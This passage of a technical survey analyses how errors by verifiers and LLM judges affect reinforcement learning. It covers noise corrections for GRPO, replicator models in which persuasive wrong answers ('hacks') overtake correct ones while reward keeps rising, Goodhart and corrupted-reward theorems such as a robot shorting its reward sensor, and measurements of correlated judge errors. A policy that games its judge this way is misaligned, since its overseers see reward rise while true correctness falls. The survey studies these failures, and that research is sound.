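where β is the strength of the penalty and s comes from the previous round. They prove that noise lowers the accuracy at which this process settles, although the accuracy stays above that of the starting policy as long as J > 0. Gupta and Joshi use the penalty to reconcile the two papers, which otherwise seem to disagree about whether random noise does lasting damage.

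The error rates may also drift while the policy trains. J then gives only the current direction of learning, and the end point is guaranteed only if J stays safely above zero. The equation takes J as given and does not model how changes in the policy might affect it.

Finally, J has to be positive on each prompt, since the equation concerns one prompt at a time. Suppose J is 0.8 on 80% of prompts and −0.2 on the rest. The average is 0.6, yet the theory predicts that the policy will get worse on a fifth of the prompts. If a prompt's answer key is wrong, J cannot be positive, because the verifier rejects every correct response, which makes FN 100% and J equal to −FP. In a real network, learning on one prompt also affects others, so learning on the majority might improve the policy on the rest, but the theory does not cover this.

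### Correcting the reward in GRPO

Under independent noise, the average update for each prompt already points in the right direction whenever J > 0. What a correction can restore is its size. El Mansouri and colleagues start from the classification correction, which replaces a reward r̃ by

(r̃ − FP)/J.

For the example judge, an acceptance again counts as 1.4 and a rejection as −0.6. In ordinary GRPO, this correction leaves every advantage unchanged, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale.

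They therefore change the divisor. One option is not to divide at all, as in Dr. GRPO, and the average gradient then equals the noise-free one. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They obtain its square by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part due to noise:

Z = variance of corrected rewards − [r̂·FN(1 − FN) + (1 − r̂)·FP(1 − FP)]/J²,

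where r̂ is the average corrected reward in the group. If 20% of responses are correct, the example judge produces corrected rewards with a variance of 0.96. Noise accounts for 0.80 of this, which leaves 0.16, the variance of true rewards at 20% correct.

The estimate is correct on average but varies widely in small groups. El Mansouri and colleagues used groups of five in their experiments. With the example judge, about a quarter of such groups would contain exactly one acceptance, which makes Z −0.08, even though a variance can't be negative. The algorithm replaces this value with a small positive number, so the choice of that number determines the size of the update.

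The method needs both error rates. The theory covers rates that differ between prompts, where the correction divides each prompt's update by that prompt's own J. In the experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of rates for all prompts and left prompt-dependent rates to future work. If the true J is 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.2 on hard ones, but the designer uses 0.5 for both, the corrected updates are 1.6 times the right size on easy prompts and 0.4 times the right size on hard ones.

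When the Dr. GRPO version uses one pair of rates, the shift by FP cancels and the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. The experiments used AdamW, which largely compensates for the overall size of the gradient, so the main remaining effect is a KL penalty weakened by the factor J. Weakening the penalty is a sensible way to address the lower end point, but it cannot change which response the policy favors.

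To estimate the rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the dataset as correct solutions and spoiled half of them, by changing numbers in mathematical answers or adding bugs to code. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of J is off by a relative error of at most e if there are at least

(2/(e²J²)) · log(4/δ)

examples of each kind. To get within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 880 correct and 880 wrong examples when J = 0.5, and about 21,900 of each when J = 0.1. The bound assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on these examples as it does in training. A judge may find an artificially changed number easier or harder to spot than a mistake that the policy makes on its own.

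An error in the estimated J changes the size of the update but not its direction, as long as the estimate has the right sign.

### Backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two further corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to Gupta and Joshi, both act after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

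The backward correction needs both error rates and, like the classification correction, becomes noisy as J shrinks. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, FN. It gives every accepted response the weight FN and every rejected one the weight −(1 − FN). For the example judge, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8.

- Correct responses have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
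- Wrong responses have an average weight of 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, which is −J.

The update therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses and, on average, has no direct effect on correct ones. Correct responses become more likely because probabilities must add up to 1. The size of the update depends on FP through J, but the designer does not need to know FP.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model, so the estimate can follow a rate that changes over time. The method suits rule-based checkers, which seldom accept wrong answers, better than lenient LLM judges. In the table of 1,000 responses in the opening section, the judge rejects 40 correct responses and accepts 540 responses, of which 180 are wrong. Checking only the rejections and assuming that all the acceptances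 are correct would give an estimated false negative rate of 40/580, or 7%, instead of the true 10%.

Both corrections assume class-conditional noise, so they don't account for error rates that differ between prompts. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticize them and the method of El Mansouri and colleagues for this assumption and for relying on accurate estimates of the rates. They found that the forward correction did not help with wrong answer keys even when they supplied the true noise rate. The equation for w suggests an explanation, since J is zero or negative for any prompt with a wrong key, and a correction based on an average rate cannot identify those prompts.

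### Where each proof uses independence

| Result | Assumption about the errors | Step that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward is FP + J·r | Error probability depends only on correctness and, at most, the prompt | Replacing a response's own acceptance probability by the rate for its class |
| Offset cancels | One false positive rate within a group | Subtracting the group average |
| Advantage gap is J/s | Errors also independent between responses | Treating the other verdicts as unrelated to the response's own |
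| Equation for w with several modes | Same FP for all wrong modes, same FN for all correct ones | Adding the modes into two totals |
| Same end point as a perfect judge | J stays safely above zero throughout training | Following the equation over time |
| Lower end point under a KL penalty | Constant rates and a new random draw for each verdict | Averaging over the draw, then repeating the same update |
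| Corrected reward is right on average | As in the first row, with known rates | Averaging the corrected reward over the draw |
| Z estimates the true variance | As in the first row, with known rates, and errors also independent between responses | Estimating the variance of the corrected rewards from one group, then subtracting the part due to noise |
| Number of calibration examples | Independent verdicts, with the same rates as in training | Bounding the error of the estimated rates |
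| Forward weights point the right way | One rate for each class, with FN known | Averaging the weights within each class |

The model of El Mansouri and colleagues explicitly includes the random draw in the sixth row. Each verdict depends on a random number that is independent of both the prompt and the response. An LLM judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text makes no such draw, so its error rates are averages over many different responses. The equation of Rad and colleagues predicts that training will reduce this variety as one correct mode crowds out the others. If the judge always rejects that mode, the false negative rate on the prompt approaches 100% as the mode takes over, which violates the prediction's assumption that error rates are constant.

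## Theory of errors that depend on the response

Suppose a judge grades three kinds of answer. It accepts correct answers 90% of the time, plainly wrong answers 10% of the time, and persuasive answers, which are wrong but look right, 95% of the time. At the start of training, 40% of the policy's answers are correct, 55% are plainly wrong and 5% are persuasive.

The judge's false negative rate is 10%. Its false positive rate is the average over the wrong answers:

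(0.55 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.60 = 17%.

J is therefore 0.73. Rad and colleagues showed that a J this high leads the policy towards correct answers when the errors are random. Here, the errors depend on the kind of answer, and the policy ends up giving almost only persuasive answers.

### Correctness rises, then falls

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, are a simple way to follow the training. Each kind of answer grows at a rate equal to its own acceptance rate minus the average acceptance rate. If kind i has share x_i and acceptance rate f_i, and f̄ is the average over all answers, then

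dx_i/dt = x_i · (f_i − f̄).

At time t, the share of each kind is proportional to its starting share times exp(f_i·t). For the example judge, this gives:

| Time | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive | Accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 46% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 71% | 20% | 10% | 75% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 83% | 5% | 13% | 87% | 0.18 |
| 6.1 | 85% | 1% | 14% | 90% | 0 |
| 20 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 91% | −0.05 |
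| 50 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 93% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 95% | −0.05 |

At first, correct and persuasive answers both grow at the expense of plainly wrong ones. Once the plainly wrong answers have nearly gone, the persuasive ones can only grow at the expense of the correct ones. If c is the share of correct answers, the equation simplifies to

dc/dt = c(1 − c) · J.

Correctness therefore peaks when J reaches zero, meaning the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. This happens when 94% of the wrong answers are persuasive (0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.90).

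The average acceptance rate never falls, because it grows at a rate equal to the variance of the acceptance rates across answers, and a variance cannot be negative. At time 50, correctness has returned to its starting value but the reward has doubled, so a designer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

The table also applies to training with a KL penalty, because the policy that maximizes acceptance minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy has the same shares as the replicator model at time 1/β. Setting β = 0.16 would keep the policy at the peak, but the designer needs true labels to find that value.

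### Why noise correction fails

When the correction for class-conditional noise, (reward − FP)/J, uses the rates measured at the start of training, correct answers receive an average of 1.00, plainly wrong answers −0.10 and persuasive wrong answers 1.07. Wrong answers as a group average zero, but the persuasive ones still receive more than correct answers do.

The same is true of any correction that multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a constant, because it preserves the order of the average rewards. In the replicator model, such a correction affects only how fast the policy changes. Here the policy reaches the same 85% peak at time 4.4 instead of 6.1, and then declines. The forward correction also has this form, and gives correct answers an average weight of zero and persuasive ones +0.05.

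Measuring the rates again during training can make the problem worse. Once nearly all wrong answers are persuasive, FP is 95% and J is −0.05, so the correction divides by a negative number and reverses the order of the rewards. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 and persuasive wrong ones 0, but plainly wrong ones receive 17. To avoid this, a correction would have to treat persuasive wrong answers differently from plainly wrong ones, and the designer would need a way to tell them apart.

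### When hacks overtake correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. Their verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of responses that it accepts and q the share of hacks among those. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

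p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up a larger share of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. The condition also applies to the three-kind example, because that judge accepts a constant 90% of correct answers. In that example, q falls from 22% to 14% by time 3.4 and then begins to rise, well before correctness peaks.

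In the replicator model, two kinds of answer with the same acceptance rate keep the same ratio to each other. A neural network's parameters affect many responses at once, so this need not hold for a language model. Moya and colleagues show that hacks can gain on correct responses even when the verifier accepts both every time. For each group, let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of its responses, with subscripts H for hacks, G for correct responses and N for rejected ones. The hacked share q grows if and only if

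(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q · |v_H − v_G|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, correct responses may sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks more confident still. Training that rewards correct responses then raises confidence in general, which helps hacks most. The leakage can be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. For given gradients it increases with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

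The condition describes only the policy's current direction and assumes exact gradient ascent on the average reward. It does not cover GRPO's normalization within groups, and Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors for such methods the largest gap in the field. Evidence about GRPO therefore has to come from experiments such as those by Egashira and colleagues, which later sections cover.

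### The distribution behind ε

The example judge is wrong on 14% of answers at the start of training and 61% at time 50, and its error rate eventually approaches 95%. A bound of ε = 15% would hold for labels collected at the start but not for later ones.

A smaller ε gives little protection. If a judge errs on a share ε of the starting policy's responses, a policy can produce only those responses at a KL divergence of log(1/ε) from the starting policy. That is 4.6 nats for ε = 1% and 6.9 for ε = 0.1%, so making the errors ten times rarer raises the required divergence by only half. The three-kind example behaves the same way. If persuasive answers make up 0.05% of the initial output instead of 5%, with plainly wrong ones taking their place, correctness peaks at 99.8% but still falls back to 40%, at time 142 instead of 50.

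Hilton and Irving described this problem in a May 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The post is about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human settles the smaller questions the argument leads to. They assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and ask which distribution μ should be. It could be either the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive or the induced distribution of questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well.

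The natural and induced distributions of questions can be very different. Trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of which are among the small fraction of natural questions that people get wrong. A low error rate on natural questions therefore does not make the method safe. For an LLM judge, the natural distribution corresponds to the test set, and the induced distribution corresponds to the trained policy's responses.

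The designer can sample questions from the induced distribution by running the trained systems, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But sampling questions does not reveal which answers are wrong. When a commenter asked how anyone could verify ε without true answers, the reply suggested either paying for more careful answers, for instance from teams of experts with more time, or raising the assumed ε until the method stops making progress and then reducing it a little. The second option sets ε by how much error the method can tolerate, so it provides no evidence about the actual error rate. A later section covers a protocol that Hilton and Irving sketch for tolerating such errors.

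El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a similar objection to testing algorithms on fixed datasets in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown them. The test underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score had a true score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

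### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is relevant to how much damage a small number of response-dependent errors can do in the worst case. It studies an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. In some states, a corruption function changes the reward before the agent sees it. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. For a language model, a state can stand for a finished response.

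Their first theorem is that no agent can guarantee low regret if the corruption is unrestricted. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption undoes the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. This is the same ambiguity as in the earlier case where a judge's labels could not rule out that the true preferences were the reverse of the judge's.

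The second theorem makes the problem much easier. At most a fixed number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. Even so, with 1,000 risky states of which only two are corrupt, the regret per step can be 0.999 out of a possible 1:

1. The agent explores every state and settles on A, which looks best. State B looks worst.
2. The agent would have seen the same rewards if both readings were false, with A truly the worst state and B the best.
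3. It has no evidence against this possibility, so in that environment it stays in A forever.

The theorem applies both to an agent that maximizes the observed reward and to a Bayesian agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The corrupt share here is 0.2%. In the theorems of Mandal and colleagues, a small share of wrong labels does limited damage if the data cover the relevant responses well. The damage is no longer limited when the learner can spend all its time where the errors are.

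This is a worst case, but optimization tends to lead to it. Everitt and colleagues point out that corrupt states scattered at random would rarely be the ones the agent most prefers. In their examples, however, the agent prefers the corrupt states because they are corrupt.

They propose two remedies. The first is to optimize less. A quantilizing agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Under the same assumptions, with the right threshold, its regret is at most

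1 − (1 − √(q/N))²,

where q is now the number of corrupt states and N the number of all states. With two corrupt states in 1,000, this is 0.09. The guarantee relies on high rewards being plentiful, since otherwise most of the states above the threshold could be corrupt.

The other remedy is to let the agent observe each state's reward from other states. The agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, in which case the majority of observations must be correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. An LLM judge has the same weakness, because it judges a persuasive answer only after reading the persuasive text.

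### The tail of the error

Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on how many states are corrupt. Another group of theorems, which apply to judges and reward models that give numerical scores, drops this assumption and depends instead on how often very large errors occur. As before, the score is s = r + b, where r is the true reward and b is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, and light-tailed otherwise. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

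El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization as keeping only the responses with the highest scores. They first assume that r and b are independent. If r lies between 0 and 1 and b follows a power law, stricter selection at first raises the average true reward, then lowers it back to what it would be without selection. This happens because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error, so it gives no information about the true reward. For this case, they suggest a rule of thumb for when selection becomes counterproductive. Under this rule, if the correlation between score and true reward is 0.9, one should select no more strictly than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

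*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not prevent this if the error is heavy-tailed. Scores have a heavy tail if, for example, a share 1/t³ of the starting policy's responses score above t.

1. Take t = 1,000. One response in a billion scores higher than this, and those that do average 1,500.
2. A new policy gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 15, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats.
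3. Now take t = 1,000,000 and give responses above this level once in 100,000 times. The average score again rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

A policy can therefore gain a large reward while remaining almost indistinguishable from the starting policy, and hence no better by true reward.

With light-tailed errors this is impossible. The best policy under a penalty β multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(b/β). If the light-tailed error b is also independent of the true reward r, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of r, so weakening the penalty always raises the true reward. If they are dependent, the second factor may favour responses with a low true reward.

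Pass-or-fail rewards are bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails. The three-kind judge still misdirects the policy because its errors depend on the response. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence also explains failures with learned reward models. In their tests, the scores of two open models looked light-tailed, and an adversarial search found no rewards close to as extreme as their theorem requires. Using the best input they found 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Yet other researchers had seen true performance fall as policies were optimized against such models.

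Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but occurs only for mediocre responses, those with r between −1 and 1. All the highest scores then go to mediocre responses. They give 0 as the limit of the average true reward among the highest-scoring responses, but it should be 1, because responses with r near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

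Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, r and b are jointly normal with covariance c. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

m · (Var(r) + c) / (Var(r) + Var(b) + 2c).

They assume that r varies more than b, which makes this positive, so the true reward keeps rising. Without that assumption the sign can change. If r has variance 1, b has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the average true reward falls by 0.25 for each unit of score. In that case, however, the score and the true reward are also negatively correlated among ordinary responses, so a test set would reveal the problem before training. A test set would not reveal the problem with the three-kind judge, because J starts at 0.73.

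In their second case, the true reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and responses with low true reward have large, heavy-tailed errors. Among responses whose measured reward exceeds a threshold m, the average true reward falls as 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 for k = 3 and 0.001 for k = 4, so a lighter tail lowers it more here. If errors of the same size had been independent of the true reward, the average would have returned to 1.

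El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is thickest for the worst responses. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward falls without limit. Checking that a judge is unbiased and has the same error variance for good and bad responses would therefore not rule out this failure.

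| Error | Independent of true reward | Dependent on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | True reward rises without limit | Rises if r and b are jointly normal and r varies more; can stay bounded otherwise |
| Heavy-tailed | True reward returns to its starting average | Can fall to its minimum, or without limit if it has none |

The left column assumes a light-tailed true reward, with no upper limit in the first row.

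### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The Goodhart theorems describe what happens after unlimited optimization. Real training stops much sooner, and which errors matter by then depends on the starting policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the path that training takes. To simplify the analysis, they assume a single prompt, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to normalization, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.

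Their first proposition gives the growth of a response's logit, the number that determines its probability. If the features of different responses are orthogonal and have length 1, the logit of response y grows at the rate

π(y) · (score of y − average score),

where π(y) is its current probability. Unlike in the replicator model, a rare response grows slowly even if it scores well. Treat each kind of answer in the three-kind example as a single response. The logit of the correct answer then starts to grow seven times as fast as that of the persuasive one. Correctness peaks at about 99%, and takes more than a thousand units of time to fall back to 40%. If the starting shares of correct and persuasive answers are swapped, J is still 0.44, but the persuasive answer's logit grows nine times as fast as the correct one's.

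Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into five types:

| Effect | Error |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores higher than the best one |
| Harmful | A bad response gets a middling score and is initially more likely than the best one |
| Benign | A response gets a wrong score that is below the starting policy's average |
| Benign | A response with a very low initial probability gets a wrong score |
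| Beneficial | A mediocre response gets a low score and is initially more likely than the best one |

Rare errors, the second benign type, are harmless only for a while. The paper's second proposition covers a limited training time T, so it is consistent with the three-kind example, where a rare error eventually takes over. Suppose true rewards and scores lie between −1 and 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1. Then the policy stays within a total variation distance of 0.1 of one trained on the true reward as long as the affected responses have a combined initial probability below 0.1 · exp(−10T). This threshold is about 5 in a million for T = 1 and 2 in ten billion for T = 2.

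Similar features between responses can shorten that time. In the general form of the first proposition, a response's logit also rises when training rewards other responses with similar features. If a rare persuasive answer resembles common correct ones, its logit can rise with theirs, much like the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

Beneficial errors, the most surprising type, can speed up training. Suppose the best response is rare and a mediocre one is common. Training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, where the gradient nearly vanishes, and the policy may stay there for a long time. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score removes this trap. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If its initial probability is p, escaping the trap takes time of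 order at least p^(−14/13), compared with at most p^(−1) without the trap. For p of one in a million, the guaranteed relative speed-up is modest, a factor of about 3 ignoring constants.

The effect also appeared in an experiment that used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in every answer, such as starting with a verb. If the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could lead it to learn both. The opposite happened with some pairs of constraints, so the starting probabilities do not determine which reward works better.

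If errors differ this much in their effects, accuracy alone doesn't show how useful a judge is for training. Shang and colleagues tested a revised accuracy measure that doesn't count a misranking when all the inferior responses score below the policy's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a proxy for the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

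## Measurements of judge errors on fixed sets of responses

In theory, the harm from a judge's errors depends on which responses it gets wrong. Researchers can study this by giving judges a fixed set of items with reference answers and checking whether the judges err on the same items, or more often on answers from certain models. Because no policy is trained on the verdicts, these studies can test whether errors are independent, but not how a policy would respond to them.

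### Nine judges with about two votes

A designer who distrusts a single judge can take the majority verdict of several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine LLMs from seven developers. In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label. On 1,000 items, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

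If the judges made errors independently at those rates, all nine would be right on about 29 items, and there would be about a 4% chance that all nine were wrong on at least one item. All nine were actually right on 290 items and wrong on 51, and on 29 of those 51 they all gave the same wrong label.

A formula from survey sampling turns this overlap into a number of votes. Count each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and let σ² be the variance for one judge. The average over k independent judges has variance σ²/k. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead

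(σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The mean correlation between Kohli's nine judges was 0.391, so they had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar language tasks and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, as in reward learning. The last column below comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own pattern of errors but errs independently of the others.

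| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different developers did not remove the correlation between them. On MNLI, judges from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different developers. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. A later section covers methods for combining correlated judges.

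### Hard items and wrong labels

Judges can appear to share errors because some items are harder. Kohli tested for this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. Shuffling keeps any correlation due to that kind of difficulty and removes the rest. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

The test is reliable only if it measures difficulty well, since an item can be easy for people and hard for every LLM. Kohli's comparison with human labellers shows how much difficulty alone can reduce the number of effective votes. It draws ten labels per item from the recorded human answers, so the draws are practically independent once the item is fixed. The ten labels still amount to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, and differences between items account for the whole reduction.

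Wrong reference labels have a similar effect. Suppose nine judges err independently on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. On a mislabelled question, each judge appears to be wrong 90% of the time. The apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.25, and the nine judges seem to have only 3.0 effective votes. All nine would seem to err on about 19 of 1,000 questions.

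Some items have more than one reasonable rating, such as a comment that is offensive in one culture and harmless in another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such items. A rater who must answer yes or no has to pick one rating, and people and LLMs may pick differently. In the study, five commercial LLMs rated comments for toxicity. The usual procedure, choosing the judge that agrees most with a single aggregated human label, selected one that performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allows for several valid ratings. If nine judges all say no where 55% of people say yes, Kohli's method records nine shared errors, although no judge has made a clear mistake.

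Ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of Kohli's result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On items where all nine judges were wrong, about half of their labels were "contradiction", which was the most common human label on only 16.5% of items. The judges all seem to apply that label more broadly than people do. Whether that is an error depends on whether human usage defines the task, but a reward model fitted to the judges' labels would learn the broader usage either way.

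### Choosing the same wrong answer

Another way to reduce the influence of difficulty is to take only the questions that both models get wrong and measure how often they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. On Helm, which has 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

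Random choice understates how often independent errors would match, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If one of the three wrong options attracted 75% of wrong answers on every question, models that erred independently would also agree on about 60% of their joint errors. An incorrect answer key also raises measured agreement, since two models that give the true answer are then counted as agreeing on an error. For training, though, the cause of the agreement matters less than its existence, because a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the policy accepts the policy's answer.

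Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict agreement. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 14 percentage points more of their joint errors, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7, and a shared architecture 8. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, agreed on 99.9% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. Picking a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that it is unrelated to the policy.

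They then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, a simple kind of LLM judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. To see why, suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a model 60%. If the model misses every question that the judge misses, both are right on 60% of questions and both are wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge marks those answers correct too, which adds 12 points and raises the model's score to 72%. If their errors were independent and they still agreed on 60% of shared misses, the score would be about 53%, below the model's actual accuracy.

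Judges of different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five graded 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from benchmarks with human ratings. For each of the seven sets that mainly used graded scales, they picked out each decision model's 12 most confident errors. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%) and the same wrong answer as the Decider in 218 of 252 (87%).

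Their baseline is stricter than random choice. It is the rate at which each LLM judge gives that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label, so it includes any general tendency to grade harshly. The baseline was 50% for Jev and 48% for the Decider. More expensive LLM judges from the same companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors (95%).

However, a judge's most confident errors tend to be on items where the human label is doubtful. Among Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. When Rao and Callison-Burch counted all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges still repeated them more often than the baseline predicts, but the difference was 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and 9 on the other. The human raters may have followed grading rules that no judge received, which could explain part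 of this difference. Shared training data could explain another part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of one of the LLM judges, labelled some of the Decider's training data, and Jev's training data are secret.

### Higher marks for similar models

Reward learning with an LLM judge depends most directly on the errors that judge and policy share. Goel and colleagues measured this similarity with a statistic called CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected of independent models of the same accuracy:

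CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models that each answer 60% of ten-option questions correctly would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/9 ≈ 38% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60% of the questions, CAPA is 0.36. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

For the nine judges described in the opening section, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84, across 39 models and 8,707 questions. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy doesn't explain, and the share is larger for most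 of the smaller judges.

This is still a correlation, and the control for accuracy is imperfect because Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions, while the judges marked free-text answers. A model that writes better free-text answers than its multiple-choice score suggests would deserve its higher marks. If such models also happened to resemble the judges, similarity could appear to raise marks even if it had no effect.

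Looking only at wrong answers avoids this problem, because every acceptance is then an error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that verifiers accept more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family than from unrelated models. Even among pairs from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. The false positive rate therefore depends on the pair of models, but the theorems on random noise treat it as a property of the judge alone.

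### Judges and their own answers

Many studies of self-preference count how often a model chooses its own answer over another model's. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this count can mislead. It treats a judge's score as the response's true quality plus a bias (s = r + b, as earlier), so a high win rate can come from either term. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other LLMs chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though it chose its own answers more than half the time.

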